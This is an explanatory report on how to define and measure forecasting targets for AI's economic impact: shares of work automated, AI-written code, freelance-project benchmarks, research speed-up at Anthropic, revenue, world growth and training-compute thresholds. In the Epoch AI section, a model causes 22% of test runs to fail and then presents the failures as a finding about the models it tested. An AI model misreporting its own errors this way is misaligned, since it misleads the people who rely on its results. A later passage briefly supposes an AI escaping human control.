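
A time horizon describes the length of single tasks. Governments and employers usually care more about how much work AI takes over, how much people pay for it and whether economies grow faster. These quantities are closer to the definition of transformative AI than any test score. But measuring them requires choosing a denominator for the share of work, an accounting rule for revenue and a price index for growth, and a different choice of any of these can reverse the outcome of a forecast.

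### What "half of work automated" can mean

Take an invented economy of 100 people who all work the same number of hours. An official list divides their jobs into 30 tasks:

| Job | Workers | Hourly wage | Tasks on the list | Tasks AI could do | Share of hours AI could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | 20 | $25 | 10 | 10 | all |
| Software engineer | 10 | $100 | 10 | 8 | half |
| Care worker | 50 | $15 | 5 | 0 | none |
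| Driver | 20 | $20 | 5 | 0 | none |

AI does all the engineering it can. It does only half the bookkeeping it could, because many employers have been slow to adopt it. The people it replaced have found new work, so all 100 still have full-time jobs. Bookkeeping has become so cheap that firms now have AI check every receipt, which would have taken another 85 people.

| Meaning of "work automated" | Calculation | Share |
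|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could do | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| Wages for the hours AI could do | $1,000 of $2,650 | 38% |
| Hours AI could do | 25 of 100 workers' hours | 25% |
| Occupations AI could do entirely | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Workers in those occupations | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| Hours of the original work that AI actually does | 15 of 100 workers' hours | 15% |
| AI's part of all work now done, by people and AI | (15 + 85) of 200 workers' hours | 50% |

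A forecast that AI would automate half of all work came true on two of these readings and failed on the other five. The task share is the easiest to change, because it depends on how finely jobs are divided into tasks. If the list had split care work into 40 tasks instead of 5, the task share would be 28% instead of 60%. The last row reaches half only because it includes checks that nobody would have paid a person to do. FAOL, the survey term for full automation of labor, would be 100% in the row on occupations.

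### Fixing the list at a base year

One of the more careful definitions comes from *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that Open Philanthropy commissioned. It starts from all human work hours in 2023 and the outputs that people intended to produce with them. In the year of resolution, somebody estimates how many human hours it would take to produce the same kinds of output or close substitutes. Then

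share automated = 1 − (hours needed in the later year ÷ hours worked in 2023)

The list gives the example of secretaries in 1960. Machines may have automated about 95% of their work, since office workers now write their own emails instead of dictating letters. Ordering screens in a restaurant count as a close substitute for waiters, even though a waiter might be more attentive.

The share of work automated depends heavily on the base year. Machines have already automated more than 99% of the labour of the distant past, according to the list, since most people used to farm and now don't. But the share is always low when measured against current work, because people move into whatever work machines can't yet do. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI also avoids this problem by referring to the tasks of 2016.

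The 2023 rule still has a weakness, because it counts every saving of human time, whether or not it comes from AI. Suppose that ordinary improvements in tools and management raise output per hour by 1.5% a year. The share automated would pass 15% after eleven years and 60% after about 62 years without any advanced AI. One of the questions on the list is how long the step from 15% to 60% will take, so a judge would need to know whether to subtract the ordinary improvements. Estimating them would require a separate research project.

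A fixed list also omits work that appears later. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. O\*NET's editors have added, dropped and re-rated tasks in twelve quarterly updates since 2023. The catalogue has no separate category for the people who prepare data for AI systems, many of whom work outside the United States. If half the workforce someday does jobs that did not exist in 2023, a forecaster could be exactly right about the 2023 tasks but say little about how people then earn a living.

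Even the same task list can produce different results when the rater changes. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere used O\*NET to produce the most widely cited estimate of AI's effect on jobs. They counted a task as "exposed" if a language model could at least halve the time it took without lowering the quality. They found that 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half. Exposure is different from automation, because a worker whose tasks all take half as long still has half the work to do.

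Lund and colleagues report that another team applied the same rubric with three newer models as raters. The models' average exposure scores differed by a factor of 3.6, so a score of 15% from one rater could be 54% from another. The raters disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix thinking with physical work. A forecast of an exposure score therefore has to name the rater as well as the list.

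### Ninety percent of code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that it might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months. He expected programmers to continue deciding what a program should do and how to design it.

The deadline therefore fell between June and September 2025. At a Salesforce conference that October, Amodei acknowledged that some people thought the prediction had failed, but said it was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with.

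AI Forecast Ledger, a website that scores public predictions, rates the forecast that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025 as "Missed" in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Alphabet reported in 2026 that AI generates half of the new code at Google, which has its own leading models and strong reasons to use them. If Google had reached only 50% several months after the deadline, the world as a whole was very unlikely to have reached 90% by September 2025.

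Both sides can be right about the facts because the forecast did not specify whose code it covered, what unit to count, or whether a line counted once written or only once it was in the product. Suppose that in one month a company's engineers write 20,000 lines and its AI writes 180,000. Of the AI's lines, 100,000 belong to one-off scripts that people delete after use, and the engineers reject another 40,000. The remaining 40,000 go into the product along with everything the engineers wrote. The engineers write the hardest parts, and each of their lines takes a person four times as long to write as one of the AI's lines would.

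| What counts | Calculation | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| All lines written | 180,000 of 200,000 | 90% |
| Lines that ship | 40,000 of 60,000 | 67% |
| Lines that ship, weighted by the time a person would need | 40,000 of 120,000 | 33% |
| Lines that ship worldwide, if such companies write a tenth of them and AI writes 20% of the rest | 0.1 × 67% + 0.9 × 20% | 25% |

"The code" most naturally means code in general, and in that sense Amodei was wrong. In October, after the deadline had passed, he defended his prediction by narrowing it to Anthropic and some of its partners. The narrower claim may well be true. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If engineers still typed as much code as they had in 2024, AI would account for 88% of the merged lines, and if they typed half as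 much, 94%. But these figures are for 2026, so they don't establish AI's share by September 2025.

Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that an eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI can also write a large share of the lines while saving only a modest amount of labour. If engineers spend 30% of their week writing code and AI takes over 90% of that, it frees 27% of their time. They could then do about 37% more work (1 ÷ 0.73), provided that checking the AI's code took no time.

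The people who grade a forecast can also change its meaning. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that hospitals should stop training new ones. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed because the number of US radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. Hinton's advice implied that demand for radiologists would fall, but his five-year prediction was about how well a program could read scans, which the number of radiologists doesn't measure.

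### The Remote Labor Index

Researchers can avoid dividing jobs into tasks by testing AI on whole projects that people have already been paid to do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 such projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, in fields including architecture, product design, video, game development and data analysis. Each has a written brief, input files and the professional's finished work. The median completion time was 11.5 hours and the median cost was $200, while the means were 28.9 hours and $633.

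An AI agent receives the brief and the files. Three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, although Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex.

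In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, automated six of the projects, or 2.5%. Those projects paid less than average, so Manus would have earned only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Counting dollars instead of projects therefore roughly halves its share. It can also change the ranking. Grok 4 completed one more project than GPT-5 (2.1% against 1.7%) but would have earned less ($858 against $1,180).

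Mazeika and colleagues also define "autoflation", the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of the whole bundle of projects when the buyer always picks the cheapest method that works. If AI does a $600 project acceptably for $20, the saving on that project is $580. Autoflation therefore includes the cost of running the AI, which the automation rate leaves out. It works like a price index with a fixed basket. With Manus as the only AI available, autoflation could not have exceeded 1.2%, even if Manus had been free to run.

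Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from July 2026, reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The previous best published score was 4.17%. The new agents had a stronger harness, so the models account for only part of the increase. The 15.8% score is 3.8 times the previous best and 6.3 times the best score at launch, though the center says the best score "more than quadrupled" in under eight months.

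Import AI (2026), a newsletter, covered the same update but reported a slightly different score for Fable 5, 16.1%. The difference is less than one project out of 240, but a question with a threshold of 16% would resolve yes based on the newsletter and no based on the center's page.

The index covers only part of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues used 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and left out projects that require talking to a client, working in a team or waiting to see results, as search-engine marketing does. They accept that an AI with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the excluded kinds of work. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews this index and two similar ones. Brand and Burnham expect scores to rise along with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over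 a profession. A score of 100% on the index is therefore a much easier target than automating all remote work.

### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Staff at Epoch AI, the group behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, tested six models on 11 realistic tasks based on their own jobs, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). They graded the results by the standards they apply to human colleagues. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model.

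A score of 65% does not mean that AI can do 65% of the work, because the output for every one of those tasks would have been sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone has to find such a mistake, which may take nearly as long as doing the experiment.

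In November 2026 Epoch AI repeated the trial with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of the capabilities index. By this strict measure, the share of Epoch AI's tasks that AI could take over was still zero.

That zero depends partly on which tasks were on the list. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If the chart task is not among the 11, adding it back would raise the share to about one task in twelve, or 8%. Removing solved tasks makes sense for a test of what AI still can't do, but if testers always remove them, the score can never show work moving from people to machines. A forecaster therefore needs a list that keeps the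 solved tasks.

### How fast research moves at Anthropic

AI companies most want to automate AI research, because faster research would lead to better models in every field. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes an O\*NET-style way to track how much of this research is automated. METR instead looked at how quickly a company's models improve.

METR had unusually close access to a developer for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), the assessment took eleven weeks at the company and the work of about two and a half full-time evaluators. The evaluators held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

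METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
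| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR suggests that the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A forecaster who can see only released models cannot reproduce the higher number.

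Research can also become twice as fast without AI alone having doubled its speed. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI would have multiplied the speed by about 1.67 (2 ÷ 1.2). A question with a threshold of 2 could therefore resolve either way, depending on whether it counts the total speedup or only the part due to AI.

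Anthropic had already come very close to such a threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August described AI as making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

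Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose that the redactions had affected them. METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's access makes it a better judge than any outsider, but a bettor who lost on its verdict couldn't examine the reasons for it. A second assessment would also need Anthropic's permission.

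Ajeya Cotra defines the end point of this trend with a thought experiment. In a forecast for 2026 in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she counts AI research as almost fully automated if the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its speed. In January she gave this a 10% chance of happening by the end of the year. The definition measures what people still contribute, without relying on lists of tasks or lines of code. But no company will run the experiment, so a panel would have to guess the result.

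### Revenue

Revenue also depends on how a company counts sales through partners, even though it seems much firmer because customers either paid or didn't. For example, news reports might put an AI developer's annualized revenue at $70 billion, and a month later at $50 billion. The developer may not have lost any customers, because the higher figure could include the full value of sales through partners and the lower one only the developer's share.

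A partner such as a cloud company may sell access to a developer's model and keep part of the price. Suppose customers pay the partner $25 billion and it passes on $5 billion. If the developer controls what the customer buys, accounting rules allow it to report $25 billion in revenue and treat the partner's $20 billion as a cost. If the partner has control, the developer can report only the $5 billion it receives. Contracts differ, so two companies with identical sales can properly report different revenue.

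Mixing the two methods also distorts growth. If a company reported $20 billion last year, counting only its own receipts, and $70 billion this year by the other method, its revenue appears to have grown 3.5-fold. By last year's method, it grew 2.5-fold, to $50 billion.

Revenue can also be annualized, which usually means multiplying one month's revenue by twelve. For a fast-growing company, the result is far more than it took in over the year. In December 2024, in a survey run by the forecasting group Sage, Cotra predicted that the leading AI companies' combined revenue would be about $17 billion. The outcome was $30.5 billion, calculated by multiplying December 2025 revenue by twelve. When she reviewed her forecasts in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra found that she had misread the question as asking for total 2025 revenue, which was very close to her $17 billion.

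Cotra then realised that the misreading did not explain her error, because she had reached her figure by multiplying Sage's 2024 baseline by a growth factor. The baseline was about $4.5 billion, but a friend who looked into it found about $6.4 billion:

| 2024 baseline | Actual growth to $30.5 billion | Cotra's forecast at her factor of 3.8 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.5 billion | 6.8-fold | $17 billion | 44% |
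| $6.4 billion | 4.8-fold | $24 billion | 21% |

With the higher baseline, her forecast was only somewhat too low. That baseline is probably closer to the truth, since Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives 4.7-fold growth for the leading companies in 2025. A question about a growth factor should state the starting value in dollars and whether a later correction to it counts.

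Cotra's median forecast for December 2026 was $110 billion in combined revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A $20 billion difference in how one of them counts partner sales would be 18% of that, enough to move a result from one side of the median to the other. Revenue data are also incomplete, because AI sold inside a larger product seldom has its own figure. Todd's figures, for example, leave out Google's Gemini.

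Revenue is also a loose guide to how much AI has transformed the economy. Sales of $50 billion a year are less than a twentieth of 1% of world output, so a company of that size could grow tenfold and still be a tiny part of the world economy. If competition cuts the price of a model by 90% and people use it five times as much, revenue halves even though the model does far more work. The clause that tied AGI to $100 billion in profit at OpenAI had a similar flaw.

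### Thresholds for economic growth

Some forecasters define transformative AI by its effect on the whole economy. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked whether AI could cause "explosive growth", meaning growth in world output of more than 30% a year. Paul Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubled over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, and fast if it did not. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey used growth of 15%.

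These thresholds are easier to compare as doubling times. If output grows at a rate g each year, it doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years:

| Threshold | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Recent world average | about 3% | 23 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 15% | 5.0 years |
| Christiano's four-year doubling | 18.9% | 4 years |
| Davidson | 30% | 2.6 years |

World output has grown by less than 7% in every year since 1960, so all of these would be a clear break with the past. A writer still has to specify how long the growth must last and what level it is measured from. If a war cut world output from 100 to 75 and output recovered to 98 the next year, growth that year would be 31%. The institute's survey excluded such recoveries by requiring output to exceed its highest earlier level by 15%.

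### Revisions and price indices

Most revisions to official growth figures are small, but some are very large. In 2016 Ireland's statistics office raised its growth figure for 2015 from 7.8% to 26.3%, mainly because multinational companies had moved patents and other assets there, which did not make Irish people correspondingly richer. In 2014 Nigeria updated the mix of industries in its accounts, which increased the measured size of its economy by 89%. Comparing the new figure with an old one for the previous year would have wrongly suggested that the economy had nearly doubled.

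World totals are steadier, because an asset that moves to Ireland leaves another country. But they depend on how statisticians add countries together. Converting currencies at rates that allow for lower prices in poor countries gives those countries more weight than converting at market exchange rates. Poorer countries often grow faster, so this method tends to show higher world growth.

Price indices cause a deeper problem. Growth should measure quantities rather than prices, but nobody can add haircuts to software without choosing prices to weigh them by. Imagine an economy that spends $5 on software and $95 on everything else. Over one year AI cuts the price of software by 90%, people use ten times as much of it, and nothing else changes:

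| Method | Calculation | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $100 ÷ $100 | 0% |
| Quantities at last year's prices | ($95 + $50) ÷ $100 | 45% |
| Quantities at this year's prices | $100 ÷ ($95 + $0.50) | 5% |
| Geometric mean of the last two ratios | √(1.45 × 1.047) | 23% |

US statisticians use the geometric mean, known as the Fisher index. Growth in this economy meets a 30% threshold only when measured at last year's prices. The example is extreme, but rapid AI progress would push real economies in this direction by making a few things almost free while housing and personal care cost as much as before. A question about growth should specify the series, the publisher, the release and the method of adjusting for prices.

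### What output leaves out, and when the figures arrive

Measured output mostly covers things that people buy. If someone uses a free chatbot to write a letter that a lawyer would have written for $300, measured output falls by $300, even though the person gets the letter and keeps the money. Free medical advice, better entertainment and time saved at home barely show up in measured output. The same is true of the most dangerous changes. An AI system could escape human control altogether, or help a small group seize a government, in a year of ordinary growth.

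Growth figures also arrive late. Nobody can confirm a four-year doubling until four years have passed, and the figures are then revised. A new technology may take even longer to affect growth, because companies have to reorganise around it, as factories did with electricity. Christiano's definition is useful for distinguishing a slow takeoff from a fast one afterwards, but a government that waited for the data before preparing would start after most of the change had happened.

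A growth threshold as high as 30% measures the speed of a transformation more than its size. The industrial revolution would have failed these tests, because Britain's economy grew by only a few percent a year at its height and the change took generations. AI that had a comparable effect at a comparable pace would satisfy Karnofsky's rough definition of transformative AI without bringing growth close to 30%.

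### Why very large growth would survive

These errors matter most when the threshold is close to normal growth. If a question asks whether US growth will exceed 3%, one revision could easily change the answer. Known errors are far too small to hide a doubling of output in four years, which requires growth of 18.9% a year. In 1996 a commission appointed by the US Senate estimated that the consumer price index overstated inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year, largely because it missed new and better products. The error would have to be more than fourteen times as large to make 18.9% growth look like 3%.

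The choice of price index also stops mattering if growth is broad. When people get 30% more of everything, growth is 30% at last year's prices, at this year's prices and by the Fisher index. Records of freight, land use and electricity use would offer a further check, since a real doubling in the output of houses, vehicles and machines would show up in them.

If official figures showed 30% growth for several years, almost everyone would agree that something enormous had happened, and no benchmark result would be as hard to explain away. If growth were only 6%, forecasters could still disagree about whether AI had transformed the economy in ways the figures missed. Past measurement errors were small, but those economies changed slowly, and the software example shows that uneven growth can open a gap of 40 points between two respectable methods.

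### The six questions applied to economic targets

| Question | Share of work automated | Company revenue | Growth in world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who publishes the number? | Nobody publishes an overall share. Research groups test samples of work, and METR needed Anthropic's permission. | Companies, often through leaks to the press. | Statistical offices and international bodies that are likely to last. |
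| Is the unit fixed independently of AI? | Partly. Hours and wages are, but somebody has to choose the tasks and the base year. | Yes, though accounting rules decide which dollars count. | Yes, though the result depends on a price index. |
| Can anyone revise past values? | Yes. Testers drop tasks, and raters change. | Yes. A change in how a company counts partner sales can move its figure by billions of dollars. | Yes, for years afterwards. |
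| Is there a ceiling? | Yes, at 100% of the chosen list, which may leave out new work. | No. | No. |
| Can those it measures move it? | Yes. A company can produce more lines of code or withhold evidence. | Yes, through contracts with partners and the choice of reporting method. | Hardly at all for the world, but companies can distort a small country's figures. |
| How closely does it bear on transformation? | Closely, if it covers work that AI actually does across the economy. A share of code or freelance projects covers much less. | Loosely. Sales can grow tenfold and remain a tiny part of the economy. | Very closely when growth is huge. Ordinary growth does not rule out a transformation. |

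## Computing power as a forecasting target

A developer can count the compute used to train a model as soon as training ends, whereas official growth figures appear long after the changes they measure. Compute also looks like the easiest target to define, because counting arithmetic operations, or FLOP, requires no theory of intelligence. *AI safety forecasting questions* asks how many FLOP the largest training run will have used by various dates up to 2050. It defines a FLOP as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers, "whatever their size".

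A panel still resolves that question with its best estimate, because someone has to decide which operations count toward a model, and developers rarely publish the total.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

During training, a language model uses each active parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the active ones are those that take part in processing a given token.) Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, which makes six in all:

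training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A hypothetical model with a trillion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this one had five trillion parameters in total, using that number in the formula would give 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times too much.

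The second method starts from the hardware:

training FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed of a chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the group's database of models, uses it to estimate the computation behind ImageGPT, an OpenAI model from 2020. OpenAI had reported about 2,500 chip-days of work on V100s, each with a peak of 125 trillion operations a second. Epoch AI multiplied the chip time by the peak speed and an assumed utilisation of 30% to get 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

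Epoch AI prefers the first method when it has enough information, because utilisation is often a guess. Utilisation typically lies between 30% and 50% for large training runs. Suppose a developer uses 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, for 88 days. At 40% utilisation, the chips perform 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as the invented model. At 30% the total is 6.8 × 10²⁵, and at 50% it is 1.13 × 10²⁶. An outsider who knew the exact number of chips and days but not the utilisation couldn't tell whether the run had passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

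### Where the count becomes arguable

Even the number of FLOPs can differ by a factor of two, depending on how they are counted. Chips usually carry out a multiplication and an addition as a single instruction. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some measuring programs count this as one FLOP, while chip makers usually count it as two. Epoch AI also counts two. A developer that counted one would report 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs for the invented model.

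Numerical precision causes a different problem. A chip can store numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and it does more operations per second on shorter, less exact numbers. Epoch AI counts all operations equally, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can about double the FLOP counted for the same chips in a day. Outsiders may not know which precision a developer used. For MedBERT, a medical language model trained on one chip for a week, Epoch AI notes that the unreported precision and chip settings could change the estimate by a factor of four.

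Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. A question about whether any model will use more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training could then resolve no if only pretraining counts and yes if all training counts. Epoch AI's database records fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) in a separate column, so a question that uses it should specify which columns count.

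Training totals normally exclude the compute spent answering users, but a model can often do better by reasoning for longer. A forecast of training compute would miss any such gain. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 2 × 10¹² FLOP for the invented model, so after 45 trillion tokens of output it would have used as much compute on answers as on pretraining.

### What the EU and California count

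Legislators had to settle some of these points because companies' duties depend on them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has unusually powerful capabilities, and so poses "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025; full copy at PPC Land, 2025) explain how to count those FLOP. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶ operations but gives much less detail on how to count them (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

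| Compute spent on | EU guidelines | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model whose outputs then train a smaller one | Does not count | Not mentioned |
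| Experiments that only taught the researchers something | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Evaluations | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Counts in full | No adjustment mentioned |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for training. Distillation is the training of a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Under the EU rules, the smaller model's compute total excludes the compute used to train the larger model, but may include the compute used to generate its outputs.

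Suppose a model with a trillion active parameters generates 20 trillion tokens, which takes 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer keeps the best 2 trillion and uses them to train a model with 100 billion active parameters, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁴. If the generated data is private, the smaller model's total is about 4.1 × 10²⁵, well above the EU threshold. If the developer publishes all 20 trillion tokens, the total for an identical model is 1.2 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold.

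The Commission made the exemption because public synthetic data may be impossible to tell from other public data. Its examples exclude failed experiments but don't address other cases, such as a training run that goes wrong halfway and restarts from an earlier saved copy.

Developers may estimate compute by any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. If a developer reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true figure could be between 6.3 × 10²⁴ and 1.17 × 10²⁵, so an honest report can put a model on the wrong side of a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

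### Models that someone else modifies

In the EU, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If a company adds 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning to the invented model, that is only 22% of the original 9 × 10²⁵, so it does not become a provider. But if the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a systemic-risk model, and the same modification would make it a provider.

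California adds the original run to later modifications, so the modified model would reach 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations and count as a frontier model. The second company might not count as a "frontier developer", because that definition refers to computing power a person "has used", and this company used only 2 × 10²⁵. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, had a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuned models, according to a California State Assembly analysis. For new models, it required both 10²⁶ operations and a training cost above $100 million at average cloud prices, so a run of the same size could have stopped qualifying as computing became cheaper.

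The legal thresholds can also move. The EU uses a lower threshold to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. The Commission proposed 10²² FLOP in a working paper but chose 10²³ in the final guidelines a few months later, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the drafts, *EU Commission* (2025). France and Germany pushed for a higher systemic-risk threshold, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). In California, a state department must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

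The Commission could therefore change the meaning of a question about "models above the EU threshold" by raising the threshold tenfold to 10²⁶ FLOP, whereas a question about models above 10²⁵ FLOP would keep its meaning. Passing the threshold also doesn't settle a model's legal status. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and that the Commission can designate a model below it. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

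### Who supplies the figures

Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. But the Commission has to protect trade secrets, so it may hold a good estimate that forecasters can't see. California's law requires a public report on each new frontier model, but the report doesn't have to include a FLOP total.

Most public figures are therefore Epoch AI's estimates. It gives each one a confidence level with a 90% interval. For an estimate of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the intervals would be:

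| Confidence level | Margin | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times either way | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Likely | 10 times either way | 9 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁶ |
| Speculative | 31 times either way | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²⁷ |

All three intervals include 10²⁶. Epoch AI classes its estimate for GPT-4 as speculative because the estimate relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of training. Knowing that OpenAI used more than 100,000 Nvidia chips for GPT-6 Astra helps only a little, since the formula also requires the type of chip, the hours and the utilisation.

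When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI can estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores. It fits curves to models whose compute and scores are both known, then uses them to estimate how much compute would normally produce the new model's scores. Epoch AI warns against using such estimates to study how compute affects scores, since they already assume a relationship between the two. A compute forecast resolved this way is partly a forecast of benchmark results. Epoch AI also used scores to search for undisclosed large models when it compiled a list of 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP. For image and video models, which lacked standard benchmarks, it relied on measures such as users' preferences.

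Experts have disagreed about whether any model has passed 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first. But in an article about SB 53, Brookings, a Washington research institute, says that no current model meets the threshold and that it is "several orders of magnitude" above the current generation. Brookings is almost certainly wrong, because Epoch AI has found dozens of models at 10²⁵, only one order of magnitude below the threshold. A judge who relied on the article would still have resolved the question as no.

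### Chips, power and spending

Forecasters can predict the total amount of hardware instead of estimating individual training runs. Chip sales leave invoices and large data centres need visible power supplies, so both are harder to hide than a training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes the last of three trackers, which together estimate how many AI chips exist, who owns them and which developers use them.

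To add up different chips, analysts often convert them to a common unit, H100-equivalents, based on peak speed. But a chip with slow memory may spend much of its time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes the Inference Performance Index, which Epoch introduced in November 2026 to compare hardware for running models by memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP per second. A forecast of "ten million H100-equivalents" has to specify the conversion, because a new index could change the total even if the number of chips stayed the same.

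Electrical power has a more stable unit. An H100 uses 700 watts, but Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 to include the rest of the server and by 1.08 to include cooling and other overheads in a modern data centre. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would therefore draw about 138 megawatts. Newer chips do more operations per watt, so each megawatt in a forecast would represent more computing over time.

These totals also include a lot of hardware that has little to do with the most advanced models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

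The final training run can be a small part of a model's development. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less compute in its final run than the older GPT-4.5, but its development as a whole probably used more. Someone who predicted in 2024 that OpenAI's next flagship would need more compute could be right or wrong, depending on whether the judge counted only the final run or all of development.

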